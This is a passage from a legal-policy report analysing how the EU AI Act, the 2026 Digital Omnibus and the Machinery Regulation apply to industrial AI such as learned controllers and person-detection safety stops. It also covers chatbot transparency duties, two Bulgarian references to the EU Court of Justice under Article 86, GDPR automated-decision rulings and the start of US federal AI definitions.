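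Logging is harder for the detector. At about 410,000 pixels per image, three bytes per pixel and ten images a second, six months of uncompressed video would fill nearly 200 terabytes. The Act doesn't require every image, but saving only the few seconds around each stop would leave out the dangerous failure, in which the detector fails to detect a person and no stop occurs. A useful log would need another trigger, such as a collision sensor or somebody pressing the emergency button.

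Ståhl and Romani describe an imaginary accident of this kind. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague of the driver who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake never engages. There is no log that would let the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver may well get the blame. Of the seven duties, logging, which has nothing to do with conversation, seems to me the most valuable for this system.

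Article 13 requires instructions that let the buyer understand and use the system properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known limits and the circumstances in which it becomes risky. For the controller, the most important of these is probably the range of conditions its training covered. For the detector, the instructions might warn that it finds fewer people in dim light, so that the factory can install better lamps.

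Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight has to suit the risks and the context, and the people in charge should be able, where appropriate, to understand the system's limits, override it and bring it to a safe halt. They don't have to approve each action, so they can oversee even a device that reacts in milliseconds. The operators at ENEOS could switch back to conventional control at any time, which is much like the override that Article 14 describes.

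The detector fits this article less well. Overriding its output means letting the robot arm move while the detector still signals that a person is in the way. Switching the detector off removes the protection unless the arm stops too. Sensible oversight means regular tests, an alarm when the camera is dirty, and a restart procedure that requires somebody to look at the floor first. A provider also can't use human oversight to avoid the high-risk category. The European Commission regards oversight as a duty that follows from the classification and doesn't change a system's intended purpose.

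Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figures. Robustness can include backups and fail-safe plans, so a detector that loses its camera image should stop the arm. A controller that keeps learning after installation needs protection against feedback that reinforces its own errors. Its maker must also guard against attackers who tamper with training data or feed it false sensor readings. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU treats Article 15's cybersecurity requirement as met where the two laws overlap.

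Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into requirements that engineers can test. According to European Parliament Research, only one had appeared by October 2026, and it covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. The maker of a shutdown system therefore can't yet look up how accurate the system must be under the AI Act.

### Allowances for industry

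Public bodies and private companies that provide public services usually have to assess how a high-risk system from the Annex III list will affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, so a municipal heating company doesn't have to do this assessment for its boiler shutdown system. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, has the same exemption. Providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU database, and they can carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

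The chemical plant's shutdown system qualifies for allowances on a different ground, as part of a regulated product. Its maker can add AI-specific risks to an existing risk-management process instead of starting a second one. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission can also limit the Act's duties where they would duplicate a product law in Section A of Annex I that protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which duties, so the amount of duplication this will remove is not yet known.

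These allowances suggest that the drafters noticed the difference between a boiler and a system that judges people. But they didn't write separate technical requirements for boilers, so the maker of a controller has to work out what a general term such as "bias" means for a thermometer.

### What the makers of chatbots have to do

An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to it. Its main duties come from Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las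 obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

Neither duty affects the learned controller or the person-detection stop. The controller outputs valve commands rather than text or images, and people don't converse with the camera that detects them. The drafters included the disclosure rule in the 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT, and limited it to systems that interact directly with people.

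The operator chatbot probably doesn't need a notice saying it is AI, because a trained employee who opens it already knows. It could still become high-risk. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes that a general-purpose system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the chatbot running emergency shutdowns. This may be part of what worried the business groups Borak described.

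A chatbot that only explains alarms and suggests likely causes should fall outside the category. The Commission's draft excludes an assistant that gives recommendations and predicts energy consumption, and recital 7 excludes "user assistance". The failure clause makes this less certain for a chatbot whose wrong answer could lead an operator to open the wrong valve.

Article 53 requires the company that makes the underlying language model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The heating company that only buys a chatbot has none of them.

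Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Article 51 presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform with decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples

For a language model, the examples are tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations, which is at the threshold. A learned controller with 100,000 parameters that trains on a billion simulated decisions needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 17 billion times fewer. No plausible valve controller will come near the threshold, even if the plant it controls is dangerous.

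The maker of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It can follow a voluntary code of practice to show how it does this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also notes that the code's measures on responsibility reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries, so here the influence seems to run from older industries to AI companies.

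## The 2026 transfer of AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the legal position of the person-detection stop more than that of any other test system. Until July 2026, the stop's maker was due to come under two EU safety laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The maker now comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to it. German industry campaigned for this change partly by arguing that AI in factories is unlike AI for consumers, so the campaign is a good place to look for direct evidence that chatbots distorted the law.

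### Two laws for one safety stop

The Machinery Regulation sets the health and safety requirements that machines must meet before companies can sell them in the EU. It dates from 2023 and will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It also covers safety components that companies sell separately, such as a camera that stops a robot arm.

The Regulation has its own rule on machine learning. It includes a short list of products that an outside body must always examine, even if the manufacturer follows every relevant standard. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software makes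 safety decisions, the machine must record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year.

The Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in April 2021, on the same day as the AI Act, and negotiators agreed on it by mid-December 2022. ChatGPT had been released only about two weeks earlier, so chatbots can't have had much influence on the law. Its rule on AI is much narrower than the AI Act's definition of an AI system. It doesn't cover a hand-tuned PID loop, which doesn't learn, or a learned controller that only saves steam, which has no safety function.

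The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the rule covers a person detector whose network stays fixed after training. The term could mean that the behaviour keeps changing in use, or only that it came from training rather than from a programmer. Even if the term excludes fixed networks, the detector is on a second list, as a protective device that detects people. Manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat such products as needing an outside assessment.

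High-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act depends on such an assessment, so the Machinery Regulation determined whether the stop was high-risk. If it was, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act also applied. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of a device both laws could cover.

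The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation did overlap in part, since both require a risk assessment, technical documentation and records. Other duties in the AI Act had no counterpart in machinery law, such as checking whether the training images include enough people who are crouching. In the Omnibus, the European Union warns in recital 42 that the two laws might overlap, but in recital 37 it describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them".

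However, the maker had to follow only one approval procedure. Article 43(3) of the AI Act required it to use the procedure in the machinery law, which would also cover the AI requirements. A more practical difficulty was finding an outside body with the authority to check both the machinery and AI requirements. The Omnibus eases this difficulty for the product laws that remain directly under the AI Act. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess those products can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions.

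### From the Commission's proposal to the May deal

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 dealt mostly with deadlines. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026), it would have delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in products. The proposal's title listed only two laws to amend, the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation, and it was still the same when members of the European Parliament voted on their amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

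The final title also names the Machinery Regulation. Moving machinery within the AI Act's own annex wouldn't have required this, so the plan to write AI requirements into machinery law was probably the late addition. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the machinery amendment as "presented at short notice" and long contentious.

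Germany had already submitted a position paper in October 2025, before the Commission published its proposal. It refers to that paper in its comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 governments. Other governments had more modest aims. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the law's main objective.

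The campaign was most public in April, at the Hannover industrial fair. In a Bloomberg interview published by The Star as *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, "miss the mark" by treating industrial AI like consumer applications. He said most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden.

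Chancellor Friedrich Merz drew the same contrast, saying that industrial AI needs more regulatory freedom than other areas such as consumer use, according to GMA News' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, a Reuters report. He promised to free industrial AI, where possible, from a regulatory "straightjacket" that was too tight. This was in line with what the industry wanted. Germany's electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI, had asked for a more industry-friendly AI Act before the fair opened, according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. The digital minister, Wildberger (2026), complained in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* that the Council's version did not go far enough, and called for an end to double requirements in industries that already have their own rules.

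Busch and Merz both clearly thought that one law was a poor fit for two kinds of AI. But they contrasted industry with consumers, and neither said that legislators had been thinking of chatbots. A day after his opening speech, Merz (2026) told business leaders in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz bei einer Veranstaltung* that computing capacity and language models would not be enough for further growth. That comes closer to a contrast with chatbots, but he was talking about Germany's economic strategy, not the wording of the AI Act.

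Busch's description of the Act is also misleading if by consumer applications he means chatbots. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so the Act was already far stricter with the person-detection stop than with ChatGPT. His complaint fits hiring and credit-scoring software better, because Articles 9 to 15 apply to those systems as well as to the stop. Bloomberg's reporter did mention chatbots, and wrote that industrial systems have to meet much higher standards of precision and reliability. If that is right, it is a reason to have strict rules in factories, but not to have two sets of them.

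Merz explained the law's faults differently. He said that Brussels had planned it many years ago, when nobody anticipated the "sheer scale and scope of AI applications". This is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis about chatbots, because it means that legislators wrote the law too early for the boom to influence them. The explanation is weak for machines, because the Commission's 2021 draft already covered AI in products and came out on the same day as its proposal for machinery.

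Industry's own products also make the two kinds of AI harder to separate. At the fair, Siemens launched an "engineering agent" that generates code, configures industrial automation and checks its own output. It is industrial AI, but it has more in common with a modern chatbot than with a valve controller.

Most governments weren't persuaded at first. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were heading for an open conflict with the Parliament. The talks collapsed at the end of the month. According to Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026), they failed over high-risk AI in industries that already have their own rules.

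Both sides had a reason to settle quickly because, without a new law, the first high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that they spent much of the night on the overlap with industrial laws, and that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's reach. Two weeks later, in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)*, Merz (2026) told the association's members that his government had worked to largely exempt machines from the AI Act. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

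A chatbot did influence another part of the same law. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised deepfakes within a few days, and Köver writes that a ban on such applications then became a central aim of the negotiations. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate or manipulate intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, so it does not affect factory controllers. The legislators added the ban without changing the definition of an AI system, which is what one would expect if public pressure over chatbots affects legislation through separate clauses for products in the news.

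### What the move to Section B does

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the AI Act applies directly alongside the product law. Section B mainly covered vehicles, ships and aircraft. Manufacturers of those products have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements only once those requirements become part of the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

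For high-risk AI in machines, Article 2(2) now leaves only a few parts of the AI Act in force. They are Article 6(1), which decides whether the system is high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and the closing articles, which amend other laws and deal with transition and review. (The articles on supervised trials will apply too, once machinery law includes the AI requirements.)

Article 6(1) still applies to AI systems under the Machinery Regulation, and the new requirements in machinery law will cover the systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text therefore doesn't support the claim by the Federation of German Industries (BDI) that these systems will no longer automatically count as high-risk. The person-detection stop is still a high-risk AI system, but for now that classification has almost no consequences. Read literally, Article 2(2) even exempts the stop's maker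 from the duty to support staff's understanding of AI. The maker of a harmless packaging optimiser still has that duty, because the optimiser isn't high-risk and so Article 2(2) doesn't apply to it.

The Commission must supply the missing requirements in a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months in this case. The delegated act must reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with four other articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

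Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, is not on the list. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. The Machinery Regulation mostly binds the companies that make, import and sell machines, so employers' duties wouldn't fit into it easily. General workplace-safety law already requires employers to consult workers about new technology, which partly makes up for the loss.

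Until the Machinery Regulation has its own European standards for AI, manufacturers can use those for the AI Act. A system that complies with those standards, or with common specifications the Commission adopts in their place, counts as meeting the corresponding requirements of machinery law. As of October 2026, this was of little help to the maker of the stop, because no harmonised standard on accuracy had appeared.

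The table shows how the dates changed for systems with and without a safety role.

| System | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Person-detection stop on a robot arm | AI Act duties from 2 August 2027, plus machinery law | Machinery law, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Learned controller as a safety shutdown in pressure equipment | AI Act duties from 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
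| Learned controller as a safety shutdown for a critical heating network | AI Act duties from 2 August 2026 | AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Predictive controller that only saves energy and can't endanger anyone | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |

The same learned controller can now come under different laws depending on what it shuts down. Its maker must follow the Machinery Regulation if it stops a press but the AI Act if it cuts the heat to a pressure vessel, although the engineering problem may be much the same. ZVEI and Siemens had asked for relief for industrial AI in general, but legislators granted it only for machinery, and chemical plants and heating networks gained little except more time to comply.

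### Medical devices and toys

Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on medical devices and toys. Linklaters reports that negotiators also considered exempting these two but did not do so in the compromise. Neither Linklaters nor the Omnibus explains why. Recital 42 of the Omnibus justifies the transfer by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", without saying what that nature is.

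Some explanations are plausible, though none is documented. Machinery law already had a rule on machine learning in safety functions, so the Commission had something to build on. Germany's campaign was about industry, and a government would find it harder to ask for lighter rules on toys. For medical devices, the Commission had separately proposed removing the overlap in December 2025, so legislators could leave the matter for later. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical-technology companies still face overlapping duties despite that proposal.

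The remaining sectors got a weaker form of relief, the Commission's new power to limit AI Act duties that duplicate a product law. The power covers specific duties of the companies involved, the Commission can't use it to reduce the overall level of protection, and the Parliament or the Council can block its decisions. It is therefore narrower than Köver suggests in describing it as a way for the Commission to take more AI systems out of the Act without new legislation. Köver also reports the European consumer organisation BEUC's criticism that the power opens a back door to deregulation. BEUC has a point despite these limits, because the Commission will judge, at least initially, whether two levels of protection are equivalent.

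### How much the transfer changes

DIGITALEUROPE called the transfer a major win and said it removes up to €600,000 of duplicate compliance costs in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. It based this figure on *European AI Standards*, a March 2025 report by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture-capital firm. The report is about the difficulties of putting the AI Act's standards into practice, and it came out more than a year before the transfer was agreed.

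A company would save the full amount only if all of it paid for work that machinery law already required. Machinery law did not already require much of this work. The maker of the stop would have had to test its training images for gaps under the AI Act, and will probably have to do so under the Machinery Regulation, since the Commission must carry over the relevant requirements. Article 43(3) of the AI Act also provided for a single assessment procedure, so the "double conformity assessment" in DIGITALEUROPE's press release involved less duplication than the phrase suggests. Companies can reasonably expect to save the effort of matching two sets of requirements, documents and standards to each other. That could be a lot for a small firm, but nobody seems to have measured it separately.

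ZVEI's *Industrial AI as the bridge to Europe's digital future* provides broader evidence of a burden. It reports that a third of German industrial companies using industrial AI see EU rules as a serious obstacle, and that 42% are considering investing outside the EU as a result. The answers concern EU rules as a whole, including data law, and a company can consider investing elsewhere without committing to it. ZVEI also claims that the AI Act adds bureaucracy in regulated sectors without making users safer. This claim is hard to accept for a person detector, because its most dangerous weaknesses can come from its training data.

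Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, warn of the opposite problem, a "two-year limbo" in which machines have no AI-specific safety rules because the AI Act's duties no longer apply and their replacements don't exist yet. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. The European Union confirms this in recital 37, which lists the relevant articles.

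The limbo is real, but the transfer didn't cause most of it. When the Omnibus passed, the high-risk duties for products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for lifts and toys as well as machines. If the Commission meets its deadline, the stop will therefore get its AI requirements at the same time as a lift. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027 it will require records of safety decisions and an outside examination of self-evolving safety components. The records are meant to show authorities that a machine complies, though, so they may not help the forklift driver in the unions' example find out why the brake failed.

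Their stronger argument is about what happens if the Commission adopts its delegated act late or leaves something out of it. On 2 August 2028 the AI Act's duties will apply to lifts automatically, but no new duties will apply to machines until the Commission has acted. It has missed such deadlines before. Its guidelines on high-risk classification, due in February 2026, still aren't final. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't make up for a missing act, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one. The instruction to reflect the "relevant" requirements also leaves the Commission some room to decide what is relevant. EUROGIP, which is more neutral, also expects the practical effect to depend on what the delegated act contains.

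There is a further gap for products that were not transferred to the Machinery Regulation. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's duties start, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. A pressure-equipment maker could therefore sell an old AI shutdown system well into the 2030s. The delegated act will determine whether makers of person-detection stops have a similar allowance.

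In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time to deal with a law that demands too much of high-risk systems. This is largely right for most high-risk systems, since their makers still face nearly the same duties at a later date. It is less accurate for machinery, where the applicable law has changed and employers no longer have some specific duties.

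The delegated act will settle much of this disagreement. If the Commission copies the requirements closely, Raposo will have been mostly right about machinery too, and DIGITALEUROPE's savings will be small. If it omits many of them, manufacturers will save more and the unions' fears will have been justified.

Siemens was not satisfied. A month after the Omnibus entered into force, trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reported Busch's complaint that an AI law takes perhaps two years to pass, and that AI models may go through six or eight rounds of development in that time. That fairly describes the models behind chatbots, but the maker of a certified safety camera has good reason to change it much less often, because a significant change can mean having it examined again.

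## Two EU court cases on billing and accident-simulation software

The EU's Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled yet on what the AI Act's definition of an AI system covers. National courts that are unsure what an EU law means can ask the Court to interpret it, and then decide the dispute themselves. In May 2026, Smith knew of only two cases before any EU court that directly invoked the Act's substantive provisions (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*). Both came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. One concerns phone bills, and the other a program that an expert used in a dispute between two insurers.

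Both requests rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone who invokes Article 86 therefore has to show that the software is an AI system under Article 3(1), that Annex III makes it high-risk, and that Article 86 applied at the time.

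### The phone bills

Yettel Bulgaria, a telecoms company, sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer argues that Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of fees. The district court sent its request on 25 November 2024. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the request's seventeen questions, seven of which cite the AI Act.

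The district court asks whether a customer can find out which algorithm calculates the invoices and what data it uses. It also asks whether judges can demand the source code, and whether a judge's review in court counts as human review of an automated decision. Another question is whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses such a system. The other ten questions are about consumer law, and most concern the compensation Yettel charges when it ends a contract because the customer hasn't paid.

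One of the disputed calculations is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a customer pays a promotional price of €15 a month instead of the standard €25, and the company ends the contract ten months early. If the company charges the difference for the remaining months, the customer owes (25 − 15) × 10 = €100. The charge may well be unfair, but the software only applies a formula that someone at the company chose.

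If all the billing works like this, the customer's claim fails at the first step, because Recital 12 and the Commission's guidelines both exclude such software. Parsa (2025), in *L’intelligence artificielle et protection du consommateur, quand l’addition ne passe pas*, treats the billing software as an AI system, but nothing in the published questions suggests that it learned anything from data. The district court seems unsure, since one of its questions refers to "artificial intelligence or another automated system". It doesn't ask how to interpret Article 3(1).

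The second step is an even bigger problem for the customer, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. Annex III doesn't mention billing. The closest entry covers assessments of people's creditworthiness, which could include a learned credit check before a company offers someone a phone contract. It doesn't cover calculating what an existing customer owes, even with a neural network.

The claim also came too early, because Article 86 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, more than twenty months after the district court sent its questions. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, so the right to an explanation may have little practical effect until then.

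### The simulated accident

The second case, C-245/25, is a dispute between the Bulgarian insurers DZI and Lev Ins. An expert prepared a report for the court using software not meant for the EU market. He adapted the software to European standards and checked its results against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions from the official notice, in which the district court describes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence".

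MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the program as software that automatically simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, while EU Law Radar refers to "actuarial arithmetic". MLex's summary gives no case number, but the questions it describes match this case.

The first question is whether such software is high-risk when a court will base its judgment on the expert's report. Six more are about Article 86 and how much checking and explanation it requires. For example, the district court asks whether the expert need only verify the result from experience or must account for every calculation and assumption, however elementary. EU Law Radar points out that requiring a full account could make proprietary software unusable in court, because no vendor would disclose its algorithm. If the expert needn't give a full account, a software licence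 could determine how much the parties learn.

Whether an accident simulator is an AI system depends on how it works. Suppose a car skidded 30 metres to a halt on a level road, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.7. Its speed at the start of the skid follows from a textbook formula:

v = √(2μgd) = √(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 30) ≈ 20.3 metres per second, or about 73 km/h

A program that only applies formulas like this one is no more an AI system than the billing software. A simulator might also try thousands of possible speeds and angles to find the collision that best explains where the cars came to rest. It would then resemble a predictive controller with a physics-based model, which probably isn't AI either, though that is less certain. A simulator that used a neural network to estimate speed from photographs of the damage would much more clearly be AI. It is unclear from the published questions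 which kind of program the expert used.

The claim is more likely to fail at the second step. Point 8 of Annex III covers AI intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help the authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. EU Law Radar concludes that, read literally, this excludes the expert's software because an expert is not a judicial authority. The words "on their behalf" make that less certain, since a court-appointed expert arguably works for the court. But the software's maker must also have intended it for such work, and an accident simulator doesn't apply the law.

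The European Commission's AI Act help pages give related examples. If a system that assists judges consists of several modules, the Commission would assess them together, so a provider couldn't avoid point 8 by splitting the system into harmless-looking parts. However, an AI system that only does preparatory work could qualify for an exemption. The maker of a simulator might rely on this if the expert, and then the judge, still had to assess the evidence independently.

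Article 86 would fit this case poorly even if the simulator were classified as high-risk. The article concerns decisions by the organisation or person using the AI, but here the expert uses the software and the court makes the decision. Both parties are insurance companies, so they cannot claim harm to their health. They could still invoke a fundamental right to a fair trial, which may be why the district court refers to that right in two of its questions.

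The district court saw the timing problem, since it asks whether it may request an interpretation of rules that don't apply yet, and whether the AI Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but continue to have effects. The second question is reasonable because EU law often applies new rules to the future effects of an existing situation. That principle would help more if the court relied on the report after Article 86 began to apply, but it wouldn't solve the problems with point 8.

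### What the Court has decided so far

No judgment in either case seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Inside Global Tech had forecast a judgment in the phone-billing case by mid-2026. EU Law Radar still listed the insurers' case as pending in August.

In July 2025 the same district court referred another case with the same party names, and on 18 December 2025 the Court declared that request manifestly inadmissible. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the district court had not given enough information. A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the national law in its case. The order does not decide C-806/24, and because the published version doesn't include the questions, it isn't clear whether they concerned the AI Act.

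The earlier requests could run into the same difficulty. One question in the insurers' case is whether the EU's ban on cartels prevents a court from relying on software made for another market, and it is far from obvious how the ban relates to the use of such software. The Court also generally declines to answer hypothetical questions, and a question about a right that didn't apply at the time may count as hypothetical. The Court could therefore close both cases without interpreting the definition of an AI system.

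The phone customer may not need the AI Act. On 8 October 2026 the Court ruled on Romanian telecoms contracts that made customers pay all the remaining instalments if they left early. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* reports that national courts can declare disproportionate termination fees unfair, and must then disregard the clause rather than reduce the amount. The Bulgarian terms are different, so the customer wouldn't automatically win. But a court can judge whether €100 is too much without knowing whether a neural network or a person calculated it.

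### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and protects people against some automated decisions without using the term "AI system". Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

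In December 2023, the Court interpreted Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for somebody who was then refused a loan. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Accepting SCHUFA's argument might have left neither company answerable under Article 22, since the lender could say that a person had made the final decision.

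The Court did not have to decide whether SCHUFA's software was AI, because the borrower's rights under the GDPR do not depend on it. SCHUFA has said that it calculates scores by logistic regression, a technique whose classification in the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act is disputed.

In February 2025, the Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Few people could understand a complicated formula, so providing one wouldn't be enough. The agency might meet the requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the person would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the agency claims that some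 of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This comes close to answering what the Sofia court asks about algorithms and source code, yet none of the court's seventeen questions cites the GDPR. Under that law, neither timing nor Annex III would have been an obstacle for the customer. The customer might still have lost, because an invoice that merely applies an agreed price might not count as a decision. The two insurers couldn't have used the GDPR for themselves, since it protects only natural persons.

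EU Law Radar suggests applying the reasoning in *SCHUFA* to the accident simulator by asking how strongly the court relies on its output. This is a sensible way to judge how much the software matters to the case, but it is less convincing as a reading of Annex III, where the maker's intended purpose for the software is central. A judge's heavy reliance on a report can't by itself change that purpose.

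Leaving out a definition of AI doesn't remove every borderline case. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), an Austrian consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically refuses to let some customers pay by instalments because of their credit scores. The Court has to decide whether such a refusal is an automated decision under the GDPR. But this dispute is about what happened to the customer, which a judge can assess more easily than whether a regression model "infers".

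Article 86 of the AI Act can apply when a human makes the decision with the help of AI, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR requires a solely automated decision, even after *SCHUFA*. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The definition of AI is therefore needed mainly for the cases that only Article 86 covers, and a legislator could have covered many of them by extending the GDPR's rule to decisions that rely heavily on a computer's output.

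That solution wouldn't help much in a factory. The temperature of a distillation column isn't personal data, and opening a steam valve isn't a decision about anyone's rights. A safety system that uses cameras to detect people may record personal data, but halting a robot arm hardly has legal effects on the worker in front of it. Workers need reliable detection far more than an explanation of why the arm stopped.

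### Chatbots and controllers in court

The Sofia court is considering whether the Act covers a billing program, so the Bulgarian cases don't show judges narrowing the Act's definition to fit the everyday meaning of AI. If anything, they suggest the opposite. They are weak evidence about the influence of chatbots, however, since none of the published questions in either case mentions one. The popularity of ChatGPT may have made people quicker to call software AI, but a customer who wants to see an algorithm already has a reason to do so, because Article 86 helps only if the software counts as AI.

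Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the Court's first case on generative AI concerns chatbots that use online press articles to answer users. In November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the Court, concluded that this may infringe press publishers' rights. A ruling on those rights wouldn't settle whether a predictive controller is an AI system.

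No court appears to have ruled on whether an industrial controller is an AI system under the Act, and Article 86 is unlikely to lead to such a case. It exempts critical infrastructure and doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel. The question is more likely to reach court if a manufacturer challenges an authority's decision to classify its controller as high-risk, but manufacturers will have little reason to do so until the postponed duties begin to apply.

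## The US federal definitions and the NIST framework

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Federal definitions of AI mostly affect which research the government coordinates, how its departments manage their own AI, and what voluntary guidance covers. They matter to manufacturers mainly because other laws and contracts can use them.

### Three definitions between 2018 and 2023

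The oldest of the three is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018). Its section 238(g), reproduced in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, lists five things that count as AI:

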